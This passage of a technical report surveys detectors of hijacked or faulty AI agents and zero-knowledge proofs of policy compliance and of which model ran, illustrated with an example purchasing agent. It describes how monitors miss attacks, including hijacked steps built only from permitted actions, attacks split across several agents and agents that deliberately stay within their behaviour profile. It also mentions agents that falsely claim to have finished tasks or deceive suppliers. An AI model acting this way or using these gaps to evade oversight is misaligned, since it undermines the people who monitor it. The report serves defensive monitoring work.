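Results are likely to be worse in practice. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the honest ones from eight, so the classifier may have partly recognised that model's style. On a second collection of about 1,000 curated runs, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64% of attacks with 27% false alarms. The method also needs examples of attacks to learn from, which most companies don't have.

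#### TrajAD and ProbGuard

TrajAD's test data contain equal numbers of normal runs and faulty ones, which were made by inserting errors such as loops and invalid parameters into correct runs. The small model outperformed four general-purpose models that had no special training. It detected errors in household tasks almost as well when those tasks were left out of its training, but its success rate at identifying the faulty step fell from 53% to 38%. This matters to reviewers because finding one bad step in a long run takes time.

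ProbGuard raises an alarm when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. On safe drives, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.3, ProbGuard still warned before every violation, though in one scenario by only a hundredth of a second. The driving software contained no language model, and the team learned each chain from just 30 runs. To guarantee the accuracy of the chains for its household agent, the team would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes no other study that treats an agent's safety as a matter of probability.

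#### Graphs of messages between agents

Detectors can also examine how several agents communicate. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents their interactions as a graph and looks for anomalies in individual nodes, links and whole paths. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) scores each agent for anomalies using its replies and its place in the graph. It also marks the words that raised the score, so an analyst can start with those.

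It is unclear how much the graph contributes. Zavrak's graph-based classifiers, which linked tool calls within a session, did about as well as a similar network without the graph and worse than the decision trees. A graph of agents may be more useful for showing how one hijacked agent misleads others. But in a system with only a purchasing agent and three sub-agents, there are few agents to compare each one with.

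#### Precision in the laboratory

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on how common misbehaviour is in the test. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. The detector flagged 10% of runs and found 72% of the false claims, and half its alarms were right. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. If only one run in 10,000 did, about one in 750 of the same detector's alarms would be right. Attacked sessions outnumbered honest ones by six to one in Zavrak's main data set, so its precision figures are an even worse guide to precision at a real company.

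### Harm through permitted actions

In some attacks, the agent does only things it is allowed to do. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a collection of agent runs, including 5,536 in which an attacker hijacks the agent. The hijacked agent uses only tools that are legitimate for its kind of work. In 900 of these runs, it reads the attacker's text, continues its own task, takes one hijacked step and then returns to the task. For the purchasing agent, that step might be a €480 order from an approved supplier among 119 genuine orders.

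Such a step may differ from a legitimate one only in details such as a file name or delivery address, which can easily look like normal variation. One of Zavrak's graph-based classifiers caught 87% of the attacks that changed both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed the input alone.

Averaging hides such a step from Isolation Forest as well as from a Markov chain. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that Isolation Forest and similar methods failed when given only the average of a run's steps. The company should therefore score individual orders as well as hourly totals. It should also list by hand which tools can change something. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a check for words such as "send" or "delete" in tool names missed 56% of the tools that an AI assistant had marked as making changes.

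An attack can also be spread over several agents. The behaviour-based detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* connects events over time for one person or machine, but doesn't connect events across different people or machines. If one sub-agent reads a confidential contract and another emails it to a stranger, each may look normal by itself. An agent aware of its profile might also deliberately stay within it.

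### Honest behaviour that looks like an attack

A detector can also make the opposite error and flag harmless behaviour that resembles an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines a detector for attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory. The researchers tested it on harmless sessions in which 13 models used stored facts such as meeting times. It flagged every session in which the agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do this routinely, so a company that switched to either model could see its false alarms rise sharply.

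New tools cause a similar problem. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* gives the same code to every tool not in its training data, so it can't use names to tell a new label printer from a new payment service.

The best remedy is to check an alarm against records that might explain it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* does this for people by flagging night-time access to important systems only if the person isn't on call. The company could check a new supplier used by the purchasing agent against the list of approvals, and a jump in orders against staff requests. This works only if the agent can't edit those records.

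### Misbehaviour that the profile has learned

Even a little misbehaviour in the training records can hide later cases. In the Markov chain described earlier, a step that never followed any of 1,000 stock checks scores 6.9. If an attacker had already caused that step after 50 of the checks, it would score only 3.0, and an alarm threshold of 4 would no longer catch it.

The studies of attacks largely avoid this problem. Zavrak assumes that the company has a supply of honest sessions, and TraceAegis learns from runs that its designers know to be normal. If TraceAegis did learn from bad runs, the company would have to delete them and rebuild the profile, because new data can add relationships between tools but can't remove those already learned.

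More data from the same agent won't reveal the problem, so the company needs an outside standard, such as the number of pages printed or the suppliers an experienced buyer would have chosen. The company can also measure how vulnerable the profile is by adding fake misbehaviour to 1% and then 5% of a copy of the training records, rebuilding the profile each time, and checking whether it still catches new examples.

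### Running a trial

A trial has to measure detection and false alarms separately. The company measures detection with seeded incidents (attacks and faults it stages itself) and measures false alarms during a quiet period of ordinary work. It should freeze the profile and the alarm threshold before the trial starts, since it could otherwise adjust them until the results looked good.

#### Seeded incidents

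A useful set for the purchasing agent would include both obvious and subtle incidents:

| Seeded incident | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 200 small orders in three minutes | Speed of detection |
| One order for €480 of unneeded toner from an approved supplier | Harm within the rules |
| Half of a week's orders going to one approved supplier | Slow changes |
| Reading a file of keys, then starting a script | Unusual order of steps |
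| First order from a newly approved supplier | Honest novelty, which should raise no alarm |

The ordering system can recognise the staged orders by a secret list of numbers and stop them before they reach a supplier. The analysts shouldn't know which alarms are staged, but somebody in charge must, so that nobody calls the police or cancels a real contract. The people who build the detector shouldn't choose the incidents. As Zavrak's results show, the trial should also include kinds of task that the detector hasn't seen.

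A small set of incidents gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the profile catches 27 of 30 incidents, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The company should report the rate for each type of incident separately, because a profile that catches every burst of orders but misses every order for unneeded toner might still have a high overall rate.

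#### The quiet period

The quiet period should consist of normal work, including a busy spell such as the end of the month. The memory-poisoning study, for example, first measured false alarms on sessions in which the agent resisted an attack, and found the problem with ordinary lookups only when it tested ordinary sessions. Somebody should investigate every alarm during the quiet period, and a random sample of sessions that raised none, in case real misbehaviour is going unnoticed.

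Proving that a false-alarm rate is very low takes a lot of data. If *n* honest sessions produce no false alarms, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3/n

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.009% would require about 33,000 sessions without a false alarm. The purchasing agent would take nine months to place that many orders. A month without false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 0.08%, which is good enough for an agent that places 120 orders a day.

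#### Alarms per analyst

The number of alarms each analyst must review in a day is easier to judge than a percentage. If each alarm takes ten minutes, an analyst can review at most 48 in an eight-hour day. The large company would need about 21 analysts to review its 1,009 alarms. With two analysts, it could review 96, so its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

The company can also set the threshold to produce no more alarms than its staff can review, and then measure how many seeded incidents are missed. An incident should count as missed if nobody has time to open its alarm.

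#### Time to detection

The measured delay should run from the first harmful action until somebody prevents the next one. It includes the time the software takes to compute a score and the time the alarm waits in a queue. Zavrak's detector, for example, scores a session only after it has ended, which is suitable for an audit but too late to stop an order.

The company should report the median and longest times to detection, and how much money the agent could have spent before detection. It should list missed incidents separately, because leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is. It also needs to repeat at least part of the trial after each update to the agent.

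### Suspending the agent or alerting a person

Software can suspend an agent within seconds. A person may need an hour to review an alarm, but can tell a busy day from an attack. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes the cost of intrusion detection as the cost of running it plus the damage from the attacks it misses. Automatic suspension adds the losses from interrupting honest work.

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, *D* the extra damage a hijacked agent would do while the company waits for a person, and *S* the cost of suspending an honest agent. Automatic suspension is cheaper on average if

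pD > (1 − p)S

or, equivalently, if D/S is greater than the number of false alarms for each correct one. For the large company that number is about 111, and for the purchasing agent it is 40. If an unnecessary suspension costs €30 in delays and staff time, the company should suspend the purchasing agent automatically only when waiting would cost more than €1,200.

A strange order for €480 of toner falls below that, so the system should alert somebody and perhaps hold that order. A sudden burst of orders is different, because the agent could use up its €20,000 limit before anybody reads the alert. Strict spending limits make automatic suspension less necessary. With a limit of €500 an hour, the agent could spend at most €1,000 during a 15-minute wait, even if a new hour began halfway through. The company should also estimate *p* separately for each type of alarm, since an alarm about 200 orders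 in three minutes is more likely to be right than one about an unusual supplier.

ProbGuard's experiments with a household agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home, show how much suspension can cost. The monitor either halted the agent or added a warning to its instructions and let it continue:

| Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 41% | 59% |
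| Warn the agent | 14% | 48% |
| Halt the agent | 3% | 10% |

Halting the agent instead of warning it prevented another 11 unsafe runs in every 100 but lost another 37 completed tasks. Halting was therefore worthwhile only if an unsafe run did more than about three times as much harm as a completed task did good. Warnings are less suitable for a hijacked agent, which may ignore them. The experiment tested an agent that made its own mistakes.

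Other researchers also advise against leaving the decision to software alone. *OpenClawBench* (2026) tests a detector that flagged 18.2% of runs when only 14.8% contained an anomaly, so at least one alarm in six was false. It warns that such a detector could block too much legitimate work unless a person reviews the alarms. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* likewise recommends using its detector to decide which runs people should check first. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring alarms makes a detector useless, while acting on every alarm is expensive. It proposes rules based on waiting times instead.

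Short of a full suspension, the company can respond to an alert by holding the suspicious order, lowering the agent's limit or requiring the head buyer's approval for the next few orders. A suspension should come with a deadline for review, so that a false alarm on Friday evening doesn't stop purchases until Monday. An attacker who learns what triggers automatic suspension could send the agent strange requests just to shut it down. Staff who can't order supplies may then ask for the monitoring to be turned off.

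## Proving that logged actions obeyed a policy

The company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show its insurer that yesterday's orders stayed within the limits, which a behaviour profile can't show. The company first has to express that condition as arithmetic.

### From a written rule to a verified proof

Everyday rules have gaps that people fill without noticing. "At most €20,000 a day" doesn't specify when the day ends, whether amounts include VAT or whether cancelled orders count. A proof can only cover an exact statement, so the company has to decide these details. It might define days in UTC, record amounts in cents including VAT, and count every order the ordering system accepted, including any cancelled later.

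Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows how to translate a logical rule into arithmetic. Each condition becomes an expression that equals zero if the condition holds and is positive if it doesn't. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)². "A and B" becomes A + B, which is zero only if both parts are zero, and "A or B" becomes A × B. A rule that the agent may buy only from supplier 12 or supplier 17 then reads

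(s − 12)² × (s − 17)² = 0

Next, the company commits to its data by arranging the day's orders in a Merkle tree, like the one for the tamper-evident log, and publishing the root. If its list of approved suppliers is secret, it puts the list in a second tree and publishes that root too. As with earlier commitments, it includes a random number in every log entry and in one spare place in the supplier tree to keep outsiders from guessing the contents.

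The company then writes the rule as a circuit, which here means a list of constraints of the form A × B = C, where A, B and C are sums of values. The numbers wrap around at a huge prime *p*, so −1 is the same as *p* − 1, and "less than" has no direct meaning. The circuit has to express comparisons indirectly, which is easy to get wrong.

To generate the proof, the company runs a proving program on the circuit, the public values and the private orders. The insurer then runs a verification program on the proof and the public values. The insurer should also check that the log's root is the one the company published for that day, and accept only one root per agent per day. Otherwise, the company could split 300 orders between two logs and prove that each contained no more than 200.

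| Step | What the insurer sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | The limits and the exact definitions | The approved suppliers |
| Commit | Two roots of 32 bytes each | The orders and the approved suppliers |
| Build the circuit | The whole circuit, which it can compare with the rule | Nothing more |
| Generate the proof | Nothing, since this happens on the company's computers | The orders, suppliers and random numbers |
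| Verify | The proof and whether it is valid | Everything in the log, including the number of orders |

The insurer should keep the whole proof, not just its hash, because an auditor can't verify a proof from its hash. *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026), a design for private location searches, stores each proof of about 724 bytes in full for this reason.

### The purchasing agent's day as a circuit

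A circuit has a fixed size, so the company pads the day's log to 256 entries, the next power of two above 200. This also hides how busy the agent was, because a day with 12 orders produces the same kind of proof as a day with 200. Each entry contains an amount *a* in cents, a supplier number, a random number and a flag *f*, which is 1 for a real order and 0 for padding. For every entry, the circuit checks that

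f × (1 − f) = 0

(1 − f) × a = 0

a and 50,000 − a each fit into 16 bits

The flag must therefore be 0 or 1, and padding must have an amount of zero. This stops the company from passing off real orders as padding to stay below 200.

A number fits into 16 bits if it lies between 0 and 65,535. The circuit checks this by splitting the number into bits, each of which must satisfy b × (1 − b) = 0. If *a* were 60,000, then 50,000 − *a* would be −10,000, which wraps around to a huge number that doesn't fit. The circuit must also check *a* itself, because otherwise the company could invent orders of −€155 until an excessive total fell below €20,000.

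All this takes 36 constraints per entry, or 9,216 for the day. Another 31 constraints check that the amounts total at most 2,000,000 cents and the flags at most 200.

The circuit must also recompute the log's root and check that each supplier is approved. The supplier tree has 64 places, 40 for suppliers and 24 spare, so the path from any place to the root takes six hashes (2⁶ = 64). Padding entries go through the same check, so each must name an approved supplier.

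| Task | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Hash each log entry | 256 |
| Combine the entries into the log's root | 255 |
| Check 256 suppliers, with six hashes each | 1,536 |
| Total | 2,047 |

The cost of a hash depends on the function. Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, is far cheaper there than SHA-256. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype whose whole circuit has 531 constraints, including a Poseidon hash of two values. One such hash therefore costs at most 531 constraints. The supplier number, amount and flag are small enough to pack into one value, with the random number as the other, so each log entry needs only one hash. This gives

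2,047 × 531 ≈ 1,087,000 constraints

The circuit has at most about 1.1 million constraints, including the limit checks and about 4,600 constraints to put the hashes along each supplier's path in the right order. The actual number should be lower because the figure of 531 also covers the prototype's own policy checks.

A circuit of this size is feasible. According to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), current software for Groth16, a common proof system, supports circuits of one million to 100 million constraints.

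SHA-256 would need far more constraints. The design in the same paper uses 25,153 constraints to tie a proof to the hash of a document. If an ordinary hash such as SHA-256 takes roughly that many, the day's 2,047 hashes would need 51 million, about 47 times as many as with Poseidon. The gateway's log uses SHA-256, so the company would do better to have the gateway build a second tree with Poseidon and sign both roots. The insurer would then have to trust the gateway to put the same orders in both trees.

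A shorter circuit is also possible. Instead of following a path for each order, the circuit can rebuild the supplier tree once, with 63 hashes, and check each order's supplier *s* against all 64 places:

(s − s₁) × (s − s₂) × … × (s − s₆₄) = 0

This is Gabbay's rule for "or", without the squares, which a single product doesn't need. It takes 63 multiplications per order, or 16,128 in all, and reduces the total to 574 hashes and about 330,000 constraints. Paths are better once the list grows to thousands of suppliers.

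### Choosing a proof system

The choice of proof system determines who has to trust whom, and how much work it is to change a rule.

Groth16 produces very short proofs, but every new circuit needs its own set-up. Somebody generates secret random numbers, uses them to make a proving key and a verification key, and then destroys the numbers. Anybody who keeps them can forge proofs, so the company shouldn't run the set-up alone. Usually, several parties each contribute a secret in a ceremony, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys theirs. If the insurer takes part, it doesn't need to trust the others. If the limits are public inputs rather than fixed in the circuit, the company can lower a limit from €500 to €300 without a new ceremony, but a new kind of rule requires one.

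PLONK needs only one ceremony for all circuits up to a certain size. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), a design for cryptocurrency transfers, instead uses Groth16 because its proofs have a constant size and a constant verification cost on a blockchain. A test on the same circuits supported this choice, since PLONK took much longer to generate proofs. The test used the PLONK prover from the snarkjs software library and did not include optimised versions, which may be faster.

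Bulletproofs need no secret set-up and work well for limits on numbers. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, uses them to show that an order is below a cap and reports a proof of 608 bytes. This figure is for a single range check, though, and the cap needs two, one on the amount and one on what remains of the cap. The size in bytes follows the formula

32 × (9 + 2 log₂ N)

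where *N* is the total number of bits checked. Two checks of 32 bits come to 672 bytes. All the €500 limits for the purchasing agent's day involve 512 checks of 16 bits, which would fit into one proof of 1,120 bytes. Judging by Gopalakrishna's timings, this would take about 1.4 seconds to generate, but the insurer would also need 256 commitments of 32 bytes each. The approved suppliers would still need a separate proof.

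With a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), the company does not have to write a circuit. A programmer writes the check in an ordinary programming language, and the zkVM proves that the check ran correctly. *zk-X509* (2026) describes one zkVM, SP1, which runs programs written in Rust, has special support for SHA-256, and can convert its proofs to Groth16 or PLONK proofs, which take less computation to verify.

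Current timings for checks like the purchasing agent's are hard to find. *PP-Mark* (2026), a watermarking system for AI-generated content, gives figures for two versions of SP1, but the PP-Mark team also changed its own program between them, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to SP1. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) used another zkVM, RISC Zero, to compile small C programs, which raised the median time from 9 milliseconds to 79 seconds.

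| System | Secret set-up | Proof size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | For each circuit | About 720 to 805 bytes in prototypes | 352 milliseconds for 531 constraints, including program start-up |
| PLONK (snarkjs) | Once for many circuits | 2.8 times Groth16's | 13 to 17 times Groth16's |
| Bulletproofs | None | 608 bytes for one 32-bit range check | 6.2 milliseconds for the same check |
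| SP1, version 5 | None for the basic proof | 40.68 MB for a watermark | 48.6 seconds |
| SP1, version 6.3.1 | None for the basic proof | 2.81 MB for a watermark | 17 seconds (projected) |

These measurements come from different tasks and computers, so they show only rough differences. That is enough to decide here, because the company needs one proof a day and it hardly matters whether that takes a few seconds or several minutes. A zkVM seems the best place to start, because more people can check a page of Rust than a circuit, and the rules can change without a new ceremony. If a proof has to accompany each order, Groth16 or Bulletproofs would be more suitable.

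Some zkVM proof formats are compact but don't guarantee to hide the input, so the company has to choose one that is zero-knowledge. The proof also covers the compiled program, not the Rust code that people reviewed. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) treats compiler errors as a threat because a mistranslated rule can still produce a valid proof.

### Designs and prototypes

Several groups have built parts of such a system, but none of them looks ready for an insurer to rely on.

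*AgentProof*, by the GitHub user dvelton, is the closest to the insurer's case. It translates a policy into numbers and hashes them with Poseidon. Its Groth16 circuit takes the policy and an agent's action log as private inputs and produces three public values: the policy's hash, the log's root, and whether the log complied. Anybody can try it in a browser, but it is only a demonstration, and its set-up uses test secrets that make it unsafe for real use. According to the project's documentation, the proof doesn't show which model ran, what its instructions were, or whether the agent applied the policy at all.

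Ethereum's ERC-8354 is a proposed standard for proving that an agent's action complies with secret rules. It gives the example of a company credit card, whose issuer keeps its fraud rules secret so that fraudsters can't learn how to avoid them. Whoever sets the rules, called a policy domain, publishes a hash of the ruleset. When an agent wants to act, the domain's software evaluates the action and produces a proof that the rules allow it. A program on the blockchain, called the guard, verifies the proof before allowing the action.

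The proof specifies the agent, the ruleset's root, the action, the party that may carry it out, an expiry time and a single-use number. The guard computes a hash from the action it is about to carry out, not from the agent's description of it, and compares this with the hash in the proof. This prevents anyone from getting approval for a €480 order and then placing one for €4,800.

Rules may change every week, and a separate circuit for each version would need its own verification key. ERC-8354 therefore requires a fixed circuit that can interpret any ruleset, with the current ruleset as private input. Proofs become slower to generate, but the guard can stay the same. A replaced ruleset may remain valid for a while so that copies on other blockchains can be updated. During that time, an agent can still use a withdrawn permission.

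The insurer needs the actions hidden and the rules visible, but ERC-8354 hides the rules and leaves the actions visible on a public blockchain. It also depends on two other proposals that are not yet final. The tests of its guard use a stand-in that doesn't check real proofs, although the project has tested a circuit separately.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes making zero-knowledge proofs part of how companies routinely build, release and maintain machine-learning models. Its framework, ZKMLOps, separates the logic of an audit from the proof system, so engineers can replace one without rewriting the other. A company could use it to prove that it runs an approved model without revealing the model. The case study audits regulatory compliance in financial risk, where regulators demand evidence that companies would rather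 keep secret.

The team also tested leading proof protocols on increasingly complex models and concluded that the approach is practical with the right protocol, especially if the proofs can run in the background. As of October 2025, Scaramuzza and colleagues had submitted the paper to a journal. ZKMLOps audits models, not agents' action logs, so the company could borrow its structure but would still have to write the rules for orders.

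Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández prove that one planned action complies with a policy before the agent carries it out. Their prototype generates a proof in 352 milliseconds and verifies it in 309, both including the time to start the program. The paper describes a constraint that ties the proof to the plan's SHA-256 hash, but the circuit has 531 constraints, which seem far too few to compute SHA-256. The prototype may compute the hash outside the circuit, in which case the proof wouldn't show that the hash belongs to the plan whose details the circuit checked. According to the paper, nobody has independently audited the circuit.

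Other projects use proofs more sparingly. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) proves facts about agents' messages after a session ends, such as the number of each type. *CATP* (2026), a tool that authorises an agent's actions on its own computer, offers Groth16 proofs as an option, with keys intended only for development. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) relies on signed receipts and removed a dummy Groth16 circuit from its published version. A system can include a proof that establishes nothing of interest, so buyers have good reason to ask what a product's circuit checks.

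### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the company knew a log with the published root and that this log satisfied the constraints. It doesn't show that the log is complete. To establish that, the company has to compare the log with invoices and other outside records.

#### False entries

Log entries may also be false. If the agent spends €4,800 and the log records €480, the circuit checks the €480. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious obstacle than the computation that proofs require.

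One reply is to have the supplier sign each order when it accepts it. The supplier tree could hold the suppliers' public keys, and the circuit could check every signature without revealing which suppliers signed. This would make the circuit much larger, and it wouldn't protect against a supplier that colludes with the company. The ordering system could instead sign the day's root, which would add very little computation. But the company owns the ordering system, so this signature would protect the insurer from a dishonest agent but not from a dishonest company.

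Gopalakrishna proposes to read the amount inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that can sign evidence of which code it runs. The signed evidence contains a hash of the commitment to the amount, and the proof depends on a hash of that evidence, so nobody can combine a genuine proof with evidence from another order. The TEE also needs its own encrypted connection to the system that holds the orders, because the rest of the computer could otherwise give it false amounts. Gopalakrishna has tested the design only with simulated evidence, which provides no hardware security.

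#### The wrong rule

Even if the log entries are true, the rule may not capture what the company or the insurer wanted. The agent could split a €900 purchase into two €450 orders and the proof would still be valid, as it would for the order of unneeded toner. Gabbay points out that a certificate shows that an action meets the specification, not that the specification is right. ERC-8354 notes that even a policy that allows everything produces valid proofs.

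Because the supplier list is secret, the company could also put an unapproved firm in one of the tree's 24 spare places without the insurer noticing. An independent auditor could inspect the list and sign the tree's root, and the insurer could accept only proofs that use the signed root. The company should keep every version of the list, because an auditor who later examines an order needs the version that applied when the order was placed.

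#### Rules about meaning

Some rules cannot be stated exactly. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded agent runs against formal rules, without zero-knowledge proofs, and divides policies into four classes. The table applies these classes to the purchasing agent.

| What the rule depends on | Example | Can a circuit check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The current action | Spend at most €500 on an order | Yes |
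| Data from earlier actions | Pay only into an account that the supplier confirmed earlier | Yes, if the log contains the confirmation |
| How recent an earlier action was | Check the stock within ten minutes before ordering | Yes, if the times are reliable |
| The meaning of text | Send suppliers no deceptive messages | No |

A list of forbidden words can't capture whether a message is deceptive, because that depends on what its author knows, what the reader will conclude and which facts it leaves out. For example, whether an agent deceives a supplier by saying "we have other offers" depends on whether those offers exist.

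The company can replace such a rule with a narrower one that a circuit can check. For example, the new rule could allow only messages built from approved templates and require that, if a message states the number of competing offers, the number matches the log. This would prevent the false claim about other offers, but the agent could no longer write freely.

The company could instead have an AI filter judge each message, then prove that the filter ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) addresses the case where developers claim to use a safety filter but skip or alter it. The evidence shows that the declared filter examined the message, but the filter may still have judged it wrongly. Checking the filter itself requires evidence about which model ran.

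### Refusing actions without a proof

A daily proof reaches the insurer after the money has gone. A gateway can block forbidden orders by requiring a proof for each order before forwarding it. Gopalakrishna's gateway does this for trading orders and by default rejects any protected action that arrives without a proof.

The agent asks the gateway for a fresh random number. It then builds the proof with this number, the order's reference, the version of the rule and the names of both agents, so nobody can reuse the proof for another order. In tests over a live connection, the gateway accepted a valid order and refused four others: one without a proof, one with an altered proof, one with a proof for a different order and one above the limit. The system can generate proofs with Bulletproofs or with a slower method that is easier to audit. In a separate test of the slower method, all 2,000 attempts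 to forge part of a proof failed. Gopalakrishna describes this as a check of the software, not as evidence that forgery is impossible, because that depends on the underlying mathematics.

The daily total needs more care than the limit on each order. If the agent prepares two orders at the same time, each may fit within the remaining budget although both together don't. The gateway therefore has to process them one after another and keep a running total, which it can do without seeing the amounts. Gopalakrishna's system commits to an amount *a* as

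C = aG + rH

where *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a random number. Adding two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the amounts. The gateway can add up the day's commitments itself and demand a proof that the hidden total, including the new order, is at most €20,000.

Proofs for each order reveal more than a padded daily proof, because the gateway sees when and how often the agent places orders. They also don't guarantee that the agent does what it asked permission to do. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise that the system may carry out a different request from the one that was approved. The guard in ERC-8354 deals with this by having the same program check the proof and perform the action. An agent that still has a supplier's API key can bypass the gateway.

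Proofs are unnecessary for orders in the company's own ordering system, which already has every amount and supplier. Ordinary code can compare them with the limits in microseconds. A proof is worthwhile if whoever enforces the rule isn't allowed to see the data, or if an outsider such as the insurer wants to check the result without trusting the company's software.

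## Proving which model ran

A proof that the day's orders stayed within the limits doesn't show which AI model chose them. Suppose the company rents model-B from a provider, and approved it after a month of tests whose results it gave to its insurer. If the provider saves money by answering some requests with a smaller model, the orders may all still be below €500, in which case the policy proof will still verify. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two other threats: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who alters the answer on its way to the user. Users can't reliably detect these changes from the quality of the answers.

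Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) lets a model provider prove that it used particular weights to compute an answer, without revealing the weights. Only whoever runs the model can produce this proof, so a company that rents its model depends on the provider to supply it.

### From weights to a proof

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies tables of numbers (matrices) and applies a few non-linear functions. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer separately:

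1. The provider arranges the weights in a Merkle tree and publishes the root, once for each model.
2. It runs the model on the request and commits to the output of every layer.
3. For each layer, it proves that it knows weights that match the published root and turn the layer's committed input into its committed output.
4. The verifier checks that the root belongs to the approved model, that every proof is valid, that each layer starts from the previous layer's output, and that the last commitment matches the answer.

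The verifier doesn't see the weights or intermediate values, and the provider can also hide the prompt from an outside auditor. The provider still sees the prompt, as with any rented model. Separate proofs need less memory than one large circuit, and several machines can work on them at once.

#### Matrix products

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many small products. Checking them all would take about as long as running the model, so Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a long sum to a single value. Take the sum 3 + 5 + 2 + 7 = 17. The prover treats the four numbers as values of a function:

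g(0, 0) = 3, g(0, 1) = 5, g(1, 0) = 2, g(1, 1) = 7

Straight-line interpolation extends *g* to all other values of *x* and *y*. The check then takes two rounds:

1. The prover sends s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 8 + x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 17 and picks a random number, say x = 10. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = s(10) = 18.
2. The prover sends g(10, y) = −7 + 32y. The verifier checks that −7 + 25 = 18 and picks another random number, say y = 4. It then needs only g(10, 4) = 121, which it checks against the commitment.

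A prover who claims a false total must send a false function in some round. Two different functions of this simple kind agree at only one or two points, and the verifier chooses from so many numbers that it will almost certainly pick a point where they differ. Each round halves the number of products left to sum, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. In a non-interactive proof, a hash of the previous messages replaces the verifier's random choices.

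#### Non-linear functions

Exponentials and similar functions have no simple form in a circuit's whole-number arithmetic. The two sides instead agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair the model used is in the table. If the model used the values S₁, S₂, … and the table contains T₁, T₂, …, Sun and colleagues look for counts m₁, m₂, … such that

1/(X + S₁) + 1/(X + S₂) + … = m₁/(X + T₁) + m₂/(X + T₂) + …

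for every *X*. Such counts exist only if all the values are in the table, and the verifier tests the equation at one random *X*. For example, if the table contains 1, 4 and 9 and the model used 4, 4 and 9, the counts are 0, 2 and 1. If the model used 5, no counts will work.

The attention step, in which the model weighs earlier tokens, needs exponentials of numbers too large for one lookup table. Because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, zkLLM splits each number into digits, looks up the exponential for each digit in a small table and multiplies the results.

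### What the proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kB. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepProve* that both systems fall short of what users need, because zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM focuses on particular components. Their system proves every token of an answer, at 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3.

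*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole text at once, taking 0.40 seconds per token for a 512-token GPT-2 text. The paper claims a 767-fold speedup over zkGPT, which implies about 307 seconds per token for zkGPT. Qu and colleagues report only 25 seconds for an inference, so the speedup probably depends heavily on the test conditions.

Proofs for larger models are less complete or harder to check. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but this covers only the main operations. Attestable, a start-up profiled in CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, claims by far the fastest result, 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one Nvidia H100 chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable calls these alpha results and does not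 name its proof system or say how much memory it needs. As of 12 August 2026, outsiders had no way to repeat the test.

| System | Model | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion parameters | 1 to 15 minutes | 1 to 3 seconds | Under 200 kB |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.70 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds | Not in the summary of results |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | 0.40 seconds per token | 0.42 seconds | Not in the summary of results |
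| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | About 14 minutes per inference (projected) | Not measured for the whole model | About 83 kB |
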